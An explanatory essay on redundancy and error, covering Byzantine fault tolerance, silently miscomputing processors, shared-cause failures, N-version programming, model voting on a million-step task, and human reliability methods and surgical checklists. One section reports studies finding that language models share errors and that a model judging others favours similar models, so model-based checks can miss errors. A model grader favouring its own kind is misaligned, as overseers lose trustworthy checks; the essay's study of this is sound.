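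With three generals, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell which is true. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 ordered to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this have often led to false results in this field, but a rigorous proof confirms this one.

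A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what he heard from the commander, and then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they all have the same three orders and make the same decision.

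Tolerating $k$ traitors takes at least $3k+1$ generals. If a method tolerated $k$ traitors among $3k$ generals, three generals could use it by each playing the parts of $k$ of them. One traitor would then control only $k$ parts, which the method tolerates, so the three could cope with a single traitor. That is impossible, so $3k$ generals are too few.

With message authentication, three generals can cope with one traitor, because Lieutenant 2 can't misreport his order. If the commander signs every order and nobody can forge his signature, Lieutenant 2 can't show a signed order to retreat unless the commander sent one. If the commander signed conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that he is a traitor, and follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. But a signature proves only who sent a message, and a faulty processor can sign a wrong result. A system that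 votes on results therefore still needs a majority of correct processors.

| How units may fail | Units needed to tolerate $k$ failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| By crashing only | $k+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| Arbitrarily, with authenticated messages | $2k+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| Arbitrarily, without authentication | $3k+1$ | 4 | 7 |

Inconsistent failures can occur without malice. *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Kopetz, 2004) gives the example of a car whose computers control each brake electronically. A faulty unit sends the brake command slightly outside the permitted time window. Each wheel's receiver accepts everything inside the window, but because of small manufacturing differences, some also accept messages just outside it. If the left wheels accept the command and the right wheels reject it, the car swerves, even though every receiver has met its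 specification. Kopetz reports that experiments have produced failures of this type.

### What the crash assumption is worth

Four units cost about twice as much as two, so builders have good reason to assume that units only crash. In 1992 Powell introduced a measure of how far such an assumption can be trusted. Assumption coverage is the probability that the assumption holds in the real system. If a design works with probability $P(\text{works} \mid X)$ when assumption $X$ is true, then

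$$P(\text{works}) = P(\text{works} \mid X) \times P(X) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the assumption is false and the system works anyway. Nobody can count on that luck, so Powell treats the coverage as an upper limit on dependability. Even a flawless design can't be relied on more than its assumptions.

His example is a system whose units last five years on average and that must run for ten hours without repair. The probability that a given unit fails during the mission is about

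$$x = \frac{10}{5 \times 8{,}760} \approx 2.28 \times 10^{-4}$$

or 1 in 4,380. Let $p$ be the assumption coverage, here the share of failures that are crashes.

A pair of units can survive one crash but no other failure. The probability that one of the two fails without crashing is about $2(1-p)x$, and the probability that both crash is about $x^2$. The pair therefore fails with probability

$$U_2 \approx 2(1-p)x + x^2$$

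Four units can survive any single failure, so they fail only if at least two of them do. There are six ways to choose two units from four, which gives

$$U_4 \approx 6x^2$$

The pair is the better choice when $U_2 < U_4$:

$$2(1-p)x + x^2 < 6x^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1-p < 2.5x \approx 0.00057 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.9994$$

So the pair wins only if fewer than about one failure in 1,750 is something other than a crash.

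| System | Missions per system failure |
|---|---|
| One unit | 4,380 |
| Pair, coverage 0.99 | 217,000 |
| Pair, coverage 0.999 | 2.0 million |
| Pair, coverage 0.9999 | 10 million |
| Pair, coverage 1 | 19 million |
| Four units, any single failure tolerated | 3.2 million |

If every failure is a crash, the pair is about six times as reliable as the four units, because four units have more ways to suffer a double failure. Powell therefore notes that a more cautious assumption is more likely to be true but doesn't always produce a more dependable system. But if only half of all failures are crashes, a pair is no better than a single unit, because a failure other than a crash in either unit can bring down the system.

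The threshold also depends on mission length. It rises to 0.99994 for one hour and falls to about 0.94 for 1,000 hours, because double failures become more common relative to single ones over longer missions. A builder who expects long periods without repair may therefore do better with the pair even if the crash assumption is fairly poor. These figures assume that the units fail independently and that the switching or voting equipment never fails.

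Some systems let the buyer choose how many units to use and what kind. Powell describes GUARDS, a European design from the late 1990s for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. It could run with two units that check themselves and stop when they detect a fault, three that authenticate their messages, or four that do neither.

### Processors that silently miscompute

A coverage of 0.9994 is hard to demonstrate. Kopetz summarises experiments in which several research groups deliberately introduced faults into components and recorded whether the components went quiet or sent messages at the wrong time. Without an error detector, about 50 went quiet for each one that didn't, a coverage of 0.98. With a detector built into the unit, the ratio was about 1,000 to 1, or 0.999. Both are too low for the pair in Powell's example. The groups found no violations when a separate central device enforced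 the timing. The experiments tested only timing, and the faults were artificial, so the ratios may differ for other hardware and for messages with wrong values.

Ordinary processors in daily use also violate the crash assumption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google was finding a few "mercurial" cores per several thousand machines. A core is one of the processing units on a chip, and a mercurial one occasionally computes a wrong result without any other symptom. According to the paper, the fault may affect only specific parts of the processor, so a small change to a program can greatly change how often it fails.

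Engineers at Facebook had found hundreds of processors that silently produced wrong results by the time *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* was published in 2021. On one of them, a core computed the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated $1.1^{52}$ correctly. The software was using the result to work out the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and left it out, and data went missing with no error message.

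*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 in every million chips in Google's data centres silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects. That is well above the industry's target of 100 to 500 per million for all defects that escape testing, including harmless ones and those that cause crashes. Across 11 types of computer, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer types were not clearly better. Mitra and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound, because tests miss some defective chips.

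In tests of known bad processors, the median chip produced 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 51 days. If a builder picked two processors at random, there would be a 0.2% chance that at least one had this kind of defect. A defective chip would have about a 0.8% chance of producing a wrong output during a ten-hour mission. Silent errors alone would make the pair fail about once in 61,000 missions, compared with once in 3.2 million for the four units in Powell's example. This rough estimate applies the median rate to every bad chip. A careful builder would screen out some of them, but closing the gap would take a great deal of screening.

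Screening is difficult too. For one widely used type of server, tests before the machines went into service caught only 12% of the defective ones that Google detected. Mitra and colleagues also report that chip makers could find nothing wrong with 36% of the selected bad chips that Google sent back to them. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), by engineers at ByteDance, reports that standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective chips used to train AI models, because many went wrong only on particular data. Some had become defective with age, so testing new hardware could not have caught them.

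*SiliFuzz* (2021), a paper on a method for testing processors, argues that silent data corruption is more dangerous than crashes in many data centres because most server software can tolerate crashes but not unnoticed wrong data. How dangerous a kind of failure is therefore depends partly on whether the builders prepared for it.

Builders can make a processor stop when it fails instead of assuming that it will. Schneider shows how to combine several ordinary processors so that they act as one "fail-stop" processor. To withstand one failure, two processors run the same program, and three others each keep a copy of its stored data. The storage processors compare the two programs' requests before saving anything, and shut down the program if the requests differ. In the simplest version, a job that needs one processor and must survive one failure takes ten, with five for the working unit and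 five for its backup. Sharing the storage processors reduces the number. The design only approximates a fail-stop processor, because enough simultaneous failures will always defeat the comparison when the hardware is finite.

### Failures with a shared cause

All these counts assume that units fail independently. Suppose three units vote, and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is

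$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or 0.03%, about 34 times better than a single unit. Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that affects all three. With probability 0.1%, all three are wrong together. Otherwise each is wrong about 0.9% of the time for reasons of its own:

$$0.001 + 3 \times 0.009^2 \approx 0.0012$$

The wrong majority now occurs 0.12% of the time, four times as often, although each unit is exactly as reliable as before.

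Adding more voters barely helps. Five independent voters would give a wrong majority about 0.001% of the time, but with the shared cause the figure is still 0.1%, even with a thousand voters. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures the beta factor. If it is a tenth, duplication can make the group at most ten times as reliable as one of its members. In this situation, removing part of the shared cause improves reliability more than adding another unit.

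Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because they often lie outside the units. Kopetz's examples include common power supplies, clocks, electrical earthing and hardware designs. He concludes that a whole chip should count as one unit, because its parts share silicon and power, and that a detector on the chip can't be relied on to catch the chip's failures. Software adds a shared cause that physical separation can't remove. Ariane 5's two navigation units ran the same program, so both failed when a number was too large for it. Two people checking the same invoice may also both miss an error if each is less careful because the other is checking.

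### Programs written by different people

Identical programs can fail together, so N-version programming uses programs written by different teams. The teams work from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system takes a majority vote of their programs' outputs. The voting arithmetic applies if the teams' mistakes are independent.

Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simplified missile-defence program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

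Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst handled just over 99% of inputs correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that in a group of three programs chosen at random from the 27, at least two would have been wrong on an average of about 37 inputs per million, compared with about 700 for a single program, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have been wrong on about one input per million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. A certifier who multiplied the failure rates together would have underestimated the group's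 failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

The result started a long argument. Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming before he worked on the dependability taxonomy, objected with his colleagues that the experiment had not followed the disciplined process the method requires. Knight and Leveson answered that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not claimed the method was useless. The results are consistent with both positions. A stricter process might have removed many of the shared mistakes, but someone would have to measure how many, and independence shouldn't be assumed without evidence.

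There is also a theoretical reason to expect shared failures. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input $x$. Averaged over all inputs, one program fails with probability $E[\theta]$, and two independently written programs both fail with probability

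$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In every other case, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Suppose one order in 50 is tricky. Each programmer has an even chance of mispricing all the tricky orders and always gets the others right. Each program then fails on 1% of orders on average. Two programs fail together on 0.5% of orders, 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. If the wrong programs all make the same mistake, a majority vote among three programs will be wrong on 1% of orders on average, the same rate as a single program. Requiring the programmers to use different methods could help if orders that are tricky for one method are easy for another.

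Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, extend this reasoning to automatic checks. They observe that engineers have argued fiercely over N-version programming but accept checks as obviously good practice, even though checks raise the same difficulty. A check is often simpler than the program it guards, so it is plausible that the two will fail on different inputs, but similarly plausible claims about N-version programming have proved misleading.

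The model implies that a check's detection coverage depends on which mistakes the program makes. A check that rejects totals below zero catches every failure of a program that sometimes gets the sign wrong, but none of the failures of a program that forgets a discount. If a check and a program read prices from the same outdated list, the check will approve every wrong total that results. The coverage $c$ that a builder measures with one component may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even if the replacement has the same failure rate.

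### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models are natural candidates for voting because asking another model costs little. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors may share a cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on public collections of test questions and on a job-applicant screening task. On one collection, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

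If two of three models give different wrong answers, there is no majority, and the system can pass the question to a person. If they give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote and the system fails silently. When two wrong models agree 60% of the time, most double errors in a panel of three would be silent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and that a model judging other models' answers favoured models similar to itself. For the reason Popov and Strigini give, a builder who uses one model to check another therefore can't assume that the check will catch a typical share of errors.

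Both studies rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, which probably exaggerate agreement because they allow far fewer wrong answers than open questions do. Some of the shared errors may also come from mistakes in the answer key, where good models would agree because they are right. Even so, the studies provide little support for treating models from two companies as independent voters. Builders can measure how much a second model adds by counting how often both models fail on the same cases from their own task.

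Models can also pick up errors from each other while they work, as Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents did when they accepted one another's claims without checking them. Models that vote on an answer should each give their own before seeing the others', and ideally look up the facts separately.

### A million steps by vote

Voting can still work extremely well. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to complete a task that a single chain of model calls could not have finished. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves, and a single wrong move ruins it.

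The system treated every move as a separate question. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, but not the rest of the history. The system repeated each question until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were unusually long or had the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

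The mathematics explains why so few votes were enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a vote is right, and suppose, as the worst case, that all wrong votes agree. If the system waits until one answer leads by $m$ votes, then the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^m}$$

The researchers measured an error rate of roughly 0.2% per question. At that rate, the chance of completing the whole puzzle changes sharply with the required lead:

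| Required lead | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 vote | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | 99.2% |
| 4 votes | 99.998% |

Reaching a lead of three takes only about three votes per step, since the model is nearly always right. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a little more voting at each step.

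All the votes came from one model, so the system lacked the diversity that N-version programming relies on. It worked because the model's errors on this task were mostly what Gray calls Heisenbugs, random slips that occur in one attempt and not the next. Several features of the puzzle helped keep the errors random. Every position has one correct next move under the rule, so the system could compare votes exactly. The position contains everything the model needs, so an error in one vote could not affect later votes. The steps are almost equally hard, and the model was right far more than half the time on each. The system also finished voting before each move, so it never had to undo one.

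The researchers supplied the rule and divided the task into steps, so the experiment is good evidence that voting can carry out a known procedure reliably, but it doesn't test whether a group of models could find the procedure. Much office work lacks these features. Two good replies to a customer's complaint will rarely match word for word, so a system must judge which replies are equivalent before it can count votes.

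The formula also shows that a single hard step can make the whole run likely to fail. Suppose that on one step out of the million the model is right only 40% of the time, and that its wrong answers are all the same. With a required lead of three votes, the right answer wins that step 23% of the time, so the whole run has at most a 23% chance of success. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to below 2%, because a larger lead favours whichever answer the model gives most often.

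## How organisations are designed around human error

People are also unreliable parts of a system, and they can't be swapped for a more reliable version. The staff who ran and maintained the machines accounted for the largest share of failures in Gray's Tandem data. In commercial nuclear power, human error was a root cause of 65–85% of incidents, according to Boring and Gertman's *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* (2016), written for the American nuclear regulator. Designers of hospitals, power stations and accounting systems therefore expect people to make certain known kinds of error, and arrange the work so that something else catches them.

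### Slips, lapses and mistakes

James Reason, a British psychologist, defined an error as the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal. He called the error a slip or a lapse if the person carried out a good plan wrongly, and a mistake if the plan itself was bad.

A clerk at a mail-order firm can make three kinds of error. If she means to type $45 and types $54, she has made a slip, an action that goes wrong while her attention is elsewhere. If the phone rings and she forgets to add the delivery charge, that is a lapse, a failure of memory. If she wrongly believes that foreign customers pay no tax, and carefully leaves it off every foreign order, she has made a mistake.

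Which check to use depends on whether the error is a slip or a mistake. Rereading the order will often expose a slip, because the clerk knows what she meant to type, but it won't expose the mistake, because she compares the total with the same wrong belief. Training can correct the belief, but it does less to prevent slips, which are typical of skilled work done with little conscious attention. Reason also put violations in a separate category. A clerk who knowingly skips a step needs a different remedy from one who forgets it.

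### Layers of defence

Reason contrasted two ways of responding to errors. The person approach blames whoever made the error for carelessness or inattention. According to *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*, this approach is still dominant in medicine, and it makes it hard to find the situations that repeatedly lead people into error because it separates the unsafe act from its context. The system approach assumes that people make mistakes even in the best organisations, and examines their working conditions and the defences against error.

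James Reason's Swiss cheese model represents an organisation's defences as a row of slices whose holes are weaknesses. Harm occurs when a hazard passes through a hole in every slice. Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people working directly with patients or machines. Others are latent failures, such as a bad design or a poor management decision, which may go unnoticed for years.

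The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979 involved both active and latent failures. According to Boring and Gertman's course notes, a minor malfunction shut down the reactor, and a backup system was unavailable at first because staff had failed to restore it. A relief valve then stuck open and coolant escaped, but the indicator light in the control room didn't show the valve's true position. The operators had learned to worry about overfilling the system, so they cut off the water that was replacing the lost coolant, and part of the core melted. Cutting off the water was an active failure, while the misleading light and poor training were latent failures.

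In the metaphor, the holes open and close at random, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) explains. That is its weakest part. Suppose a hospital has three barriers against a wrong dose, and each misses one error in ten on a normal shift. If they fail independently, one error in 1,000 reaches the patient. Now suppose one shift in 20 is understaffed, and each barrier misses half the errors on those shifts:

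$$0.95 \times 0.1^3 + 0.05 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.0072$$

About seven errors in 1,000 now reach the patient, and 87% of those occur on the understaffed shifts. A latent failure can weaken several barriers at once, just as a shared cause can make backup computers fail together. In this example, though, the manager knows from the rota which shifts are dangerous.

### Putting a number on human error

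Engineers who calculate the risk of a nuclear accident need failure rates for the operators as well as for the pumps, and human reliability analysis supplies them. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann described in their 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. An analyst breaks a task into small steps, looks up a base error probability for each in the handbook's tables, and adjusts it for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience. The analyst then corrects for dependence between steps, multiplies the probabilities along each path that leads to failure, and adds the results.

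The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which Williams proposed in 1985, is quicker. It has nine general types of task, each with a base probability $P_0$, and 38 conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition $i$ has a maximum multiplier $M_i$, and the analyst judges what proportion $a_i$ of the full effect applies:

$$P = P_0 \times \prod_i \left[(M_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\right]$$

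Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, work through an example. An operator has to return a system to its original state by following a procedure, with some checking. The base probability for this type of task is 0.003, but three conditions apply:

| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion that applies | Resulting factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is inexperienced | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
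| The task needs the opposite technique to the familiar one | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

$$0.003 \times 1.8 \times 6 \times 3.4 \approx 0.11$$

The conditions raise the error rate from about one in 330 attempts to one in nine, or about 0.11. The calculation also shows where to spend money. Redesigning the task so that the familiar technique works would reduce the probability of error to about 0.018, while giving the operator more experience would reduce it to 0.061 at best.

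Analysts account for time pressure and stress in the same way. SPAR-H, a simplified method based largely on THERP, starts with a 0.001 probability of error in carrying out an action. The analyst multiplies this by 10 if there is barely enough time, by 2 if stress is high and by 3 if the operator has little training, which gives 0.06 if all three apply.

Multiplication can produce nonsense at the top of the scale. HEART's base probability for a complex task that needs a high level of skill is 0.16, and time pressure can multiply it by 11, which gives 1.76. HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, tells analysts to read anything above 1 as certain failure. SPAR-H has a neater correction for cases with several adverse conditions. If $F$ is the product of the multipliers, then

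$$P = \frac{P_0 F}{P_0(F-1) + 1}$$

This multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. It barely changes small values. For example, the 0.06 above becomes 0.057.

Now add a second person who checks the operator's work. A shortened version of THERP assumes that a check fails to recover an error one time in ten. If the checker is independent, the 0.11 falls to 0.011. But two colleagues on the same shift, with the same training and the same instructions, are rarely independent. THERP has five levels of dependence, and Boring and Gertman give the formulas that turn the checker's independent failure probability $p$ into a conditional one, the probability that the checker fails given that the operator already has:

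| Dependence | Formula | Checker misses the error | Error remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $p$ | 10% | 1 time in 91 |
| Low | $(1+19p)/20$ | 14.5% | 1 time in 63 |
| Moderate | $(1+6p)/7$ | 23% | 1 time in 40 |
| High | $(1+p)/2$ | 55% | 1 time in 17 |
| Complete | $1$ | 100% | 1 time in 9 |

With high dependence, the second person catches less than half of the errors. SPAR-H also limits the credit for further checkers by requiring analysts to assume at least moderate dependence for the third failure in a series and at least high dependence for the fourth.

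Bell and Holroyd describe a 1997 test, run by Kirwan and colleagues, in which 30 practitioners each estimated 30 human error probabilities whose true values the organisers knew. Ten used THERP, ten used HEART and ten used a third method. The estimates correlated significantly with the true values, and no method outperformed the others. Kirwan and colleagues found that 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to show which tasks need attention, but not to certify that an operator errs less than once in 1,000 attempts, since the true figure could easily be once in 100.

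The rates also apply only to the kind of work they came from. Boring and Gertman illustrate this with a concert pianist. THERP's range for routine, repetitive actions is 0.003 to 0.01 errors per action, and the first movement of one Mozart concerto has 3,996 critical keystrokes. At those rates the pianist would play between 12 and 40 wrong notes, too many to sustain a career.

### Safeguards and the errors they answer

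*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists some of the safeguards people have developed against their own errors. Casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the limb to be operated on before surgery and count the instruments afterwards, accountants use double-entry bookkeeping, and courts hear appeals. Industry also uses connectors that fit only one way and rules that require two people to act together. Each safeguard addresses a particular kind of error and misses others.

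| Safeguard | Error it answers | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument count | Lapse: a sponge stays in the patient | Counts before and after must agree | A miscount that hides the loss |
| Site marking | Slip: left for right | Staff mark the limb while the patient can object | A wrong diagnosis |
| Double-entry bookkeeping | Slip in recording a payment | Every payment goes into two accounts, and the totals must balance | A payment nobody recorded |
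| Connector that fits one way | Slip: attaching the wrong hose | The wrong hose doesn't fit | The wrong gas behind the right connector |
| Staff rotation | Slips and lapses as attention fades | A fresh person takes over | A mistake that both people share |
| Two-person rule | A slip or a deliberate act by one person | Neither can act alone | Collusion, or a second person who just agrees |
| Appeal | Mistake of judgement | Different people examine the reasons | A case that nobody appeals |

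Only the connector makes the wrong action physically impossible, so it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The others rely on people, who can fail too. Double-entry bookkeeping comes close to an automatic check because arithmetic exposes the imbalance, but somebody still has to find its cause.

Most of these safeguards work even if the person who made the error doesn't report it. A surgeon who has left a sponge in a patient doesn't know it, and neither does a bookkeeper who has swapped two digits. But these kinds of error are known in advance, so a simple test can check for them.

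*Risk Factors for Retained Instruments and Sponges after Surgery* (Gawande et al., 2003) compared 54 patients who had an object left inside them with 235 similar patients who did not. A third of the first group had had emergency surgery, against 7% of the second, so the lapses were concentrated where one would expect. But in the cases where staff had counted, they believed the final count was correct 88% of the time. The study leaves out lapses that a count caught, so this figure doesn't measure how often counts work. In most of the lapses that remained, though, the count gave no warning, so repeating it by the same method may add less than an X-ray, which would fail for different reasons.

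### Trials of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist combines several of these safeguards. The team goes through its 19 items aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the marked surgical site and completing the counts of instruments, sponges and needles.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania. The study followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

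Those are very large effects for a list of questions. But the study had no control group, so its results would also include the effect of anything else that improved over the same months. The teams also knew researchers were watching them.

The adoption of surgical checklists in hospitals across Ontario made it possible to test them under ordinary conditions. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after in 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

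A modest benefit is still quite possible in the Ontario results, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range excludes the near-halving found in the eight-city study. In an editorial on the Ontario results, Leape (2014) thought the most likely explanation was that many teams hadn't really used the checklist, even though hospitals reported very high compliance. If Leape is right, the safeguard can itself fail silently, because a team can tick 19 boxes without stopping to talk and compliance figures don't detect this.

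*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a study with a stronger design. Surgical units in two Norwegian hospitals introduced the checklist one after another in random order, so that units still waiting served as controls. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could have been chance. Together, the three studies suggest that the checklist reduces complications where teams use it properly, and that ordering hospitals to adopt it achieves much less.

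Operations on the wrong limb are so rare that it is hard to show whether site marking prevents them. Kwaan and colleagues (2006) estimated from insurance records that surgeons operate on the wrong site about once in 113,000 operations, excluding spinal operations. At that rate, there would be about one case in Ontario every three months. The case for marking therefore rests mostly on its low cost and on how directly it addresses the error.

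### Does a second nurse catch the first one's error?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Koyama and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of the practice and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. They concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking prevents more errors than a single check.

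Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and compared each dose with the patient's records. Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made an independent check for 36 of these, or 1%. For 92.5% they made a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, such as the dose she had calculated. Double-checking was not significantly associated with errors among these doses. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours of work per 1,000 doses.

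This looks like the lower rows of the dependence table. A nurse who hears "that's 5 millilitres, isn't it?" before she has worked out the dose is no longer an independent checker. When the rules didn't require a second check, the odds of an error were 29% lower if nurses chose to make one anyway. Perhaps people check more carefully when they see a reason to, but the nurses chose which doses to check, so those doses may have differed in other ways.

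Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested in a simulation how much a second nurse adds to a medicine check. They randomly assigned nurses to check alone or in pairs, and planted two errors. Single nurses caught a wrong dose 9% of the time, and pairs 33%. Single nurses caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs 100%. These percentages are very uncertain because the study had only 43 pairs. Still, even pairs usually missed the wrong dose, which required a calculation to detect, whereas detecting the wrong vial only required reading a label.

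Adding people can also make errors more likely. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, recommend multiplying the error probability by 1.2 when a team has more members than the task needs. They base this on very few studies, one of which found that learner drivers were more likely to fail their test with another candidate in the car.

### Schneier and Sanders's argument

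Schneier and Sanders use the history of such safeguards to argue that AI needs new ones. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong.
2. Human errors vary with conditions such as fatigue and distraction.
3. Human errors often come with admitted ignorance. The person who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know".
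4. Existing safeguards suit errors with these features.
5. Errors by language models lack them. They come at seemingly random times, spread across topics, and the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong.
6. Existing safeguards will therefore miss many of these errors, so developers need to build new safeguards or make the errors more human.

They don't claim that the two kinds of error have nothing in common. People's survey answers also change with the wording of the question, and some tricks that fool language models would fool a person. The fifth premise is about AI, and researchers have since tested it, with mixed results. The first three are about people, and HEART's data make it possible to check two of them.

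Bell and Williams searched about 25,000 papers for evidence on the conditions that cause errors, and used the 180 that met their standards. Unfamiliarity with a task can multiply errors by about 17. Fatigue has much less effect. Each 24 hours without sleep multiplies errors by about 1.2, and people are about 2.4 times as likely to err at their worst time of day, around 3 a.m., as at their best, around 4 p.m. Distraction multiplies errors by two to four, less than the researchers had expected.

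Suppose that one task in ten is unfamiliar to the person doing it, and that errors are 17 times as common on those tasks. That tenth of the work then contains 65% of the errors, so checking it alone covers most of them. If instead a tenth of the work is done at the worst time of night, when errors are 2.4 times as common, it contains only 21% of them. *Tackling medication errors* (2025) makes the broader claim that error-prone situations can be predicted and prevented. This is true of some, but many errors are made by alert people doing familiar work. Reason calls these errors slips, and they don't come from gaps in knowledge.

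The third premise is the weakest. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests* (Meyer et al., 2013), 118 doctors were given two easier cases and two harder ones. They diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only fell from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. A hospital that relied on these doctors to say when they were unsure would have missed most of their errors. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different and That's a Problem* (2025), a short response to the essay, remarks that people can be confidently wrong too.

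Schneier and Sanders's examples don't depend on admitted ignorance either. Surgical counts, surgical site marks and double-entry bookkeeping all guard against errors that people don't know they have made. But these safeguards do require a short list of likely errors. The argument would be stronger if it rested on that requirement, because people have done surgery and bookkeeping for long enough that others know most of the ways such work goes wrong.

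### Selection, punishment and bizarre failures

Schneier and Sanders accept that people sometimes fail in ways nobody expected, but say that such failures are rare, often point to a more serious problem, and tend to keep people out of decision-making jobs. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. He held a valid licence and medical certificate. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors against hijackers. Human reliability analysis would not have covered the case, because Boring and Gertman's definition of human error excludes malevolent acts. After the crash, the European regulator recommended that two people always stay in the cockpit.

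Much of the apparent predictability of human error comes from the institutions that train and select people. Concert pianists have practised for decades, and competitions have removed most of the people who play more wrong notes. Pilots, surgeons and accountants pass examinations, work under supervision and lose their licences if they fail too badly. The people who remain make fewer errors, and their errors are more alike because they learned the same procedures. The errors of a randomly chosen adult doing the same job would be much harder to guard against. Human error is therefore most predictable in old professions with strict entry.

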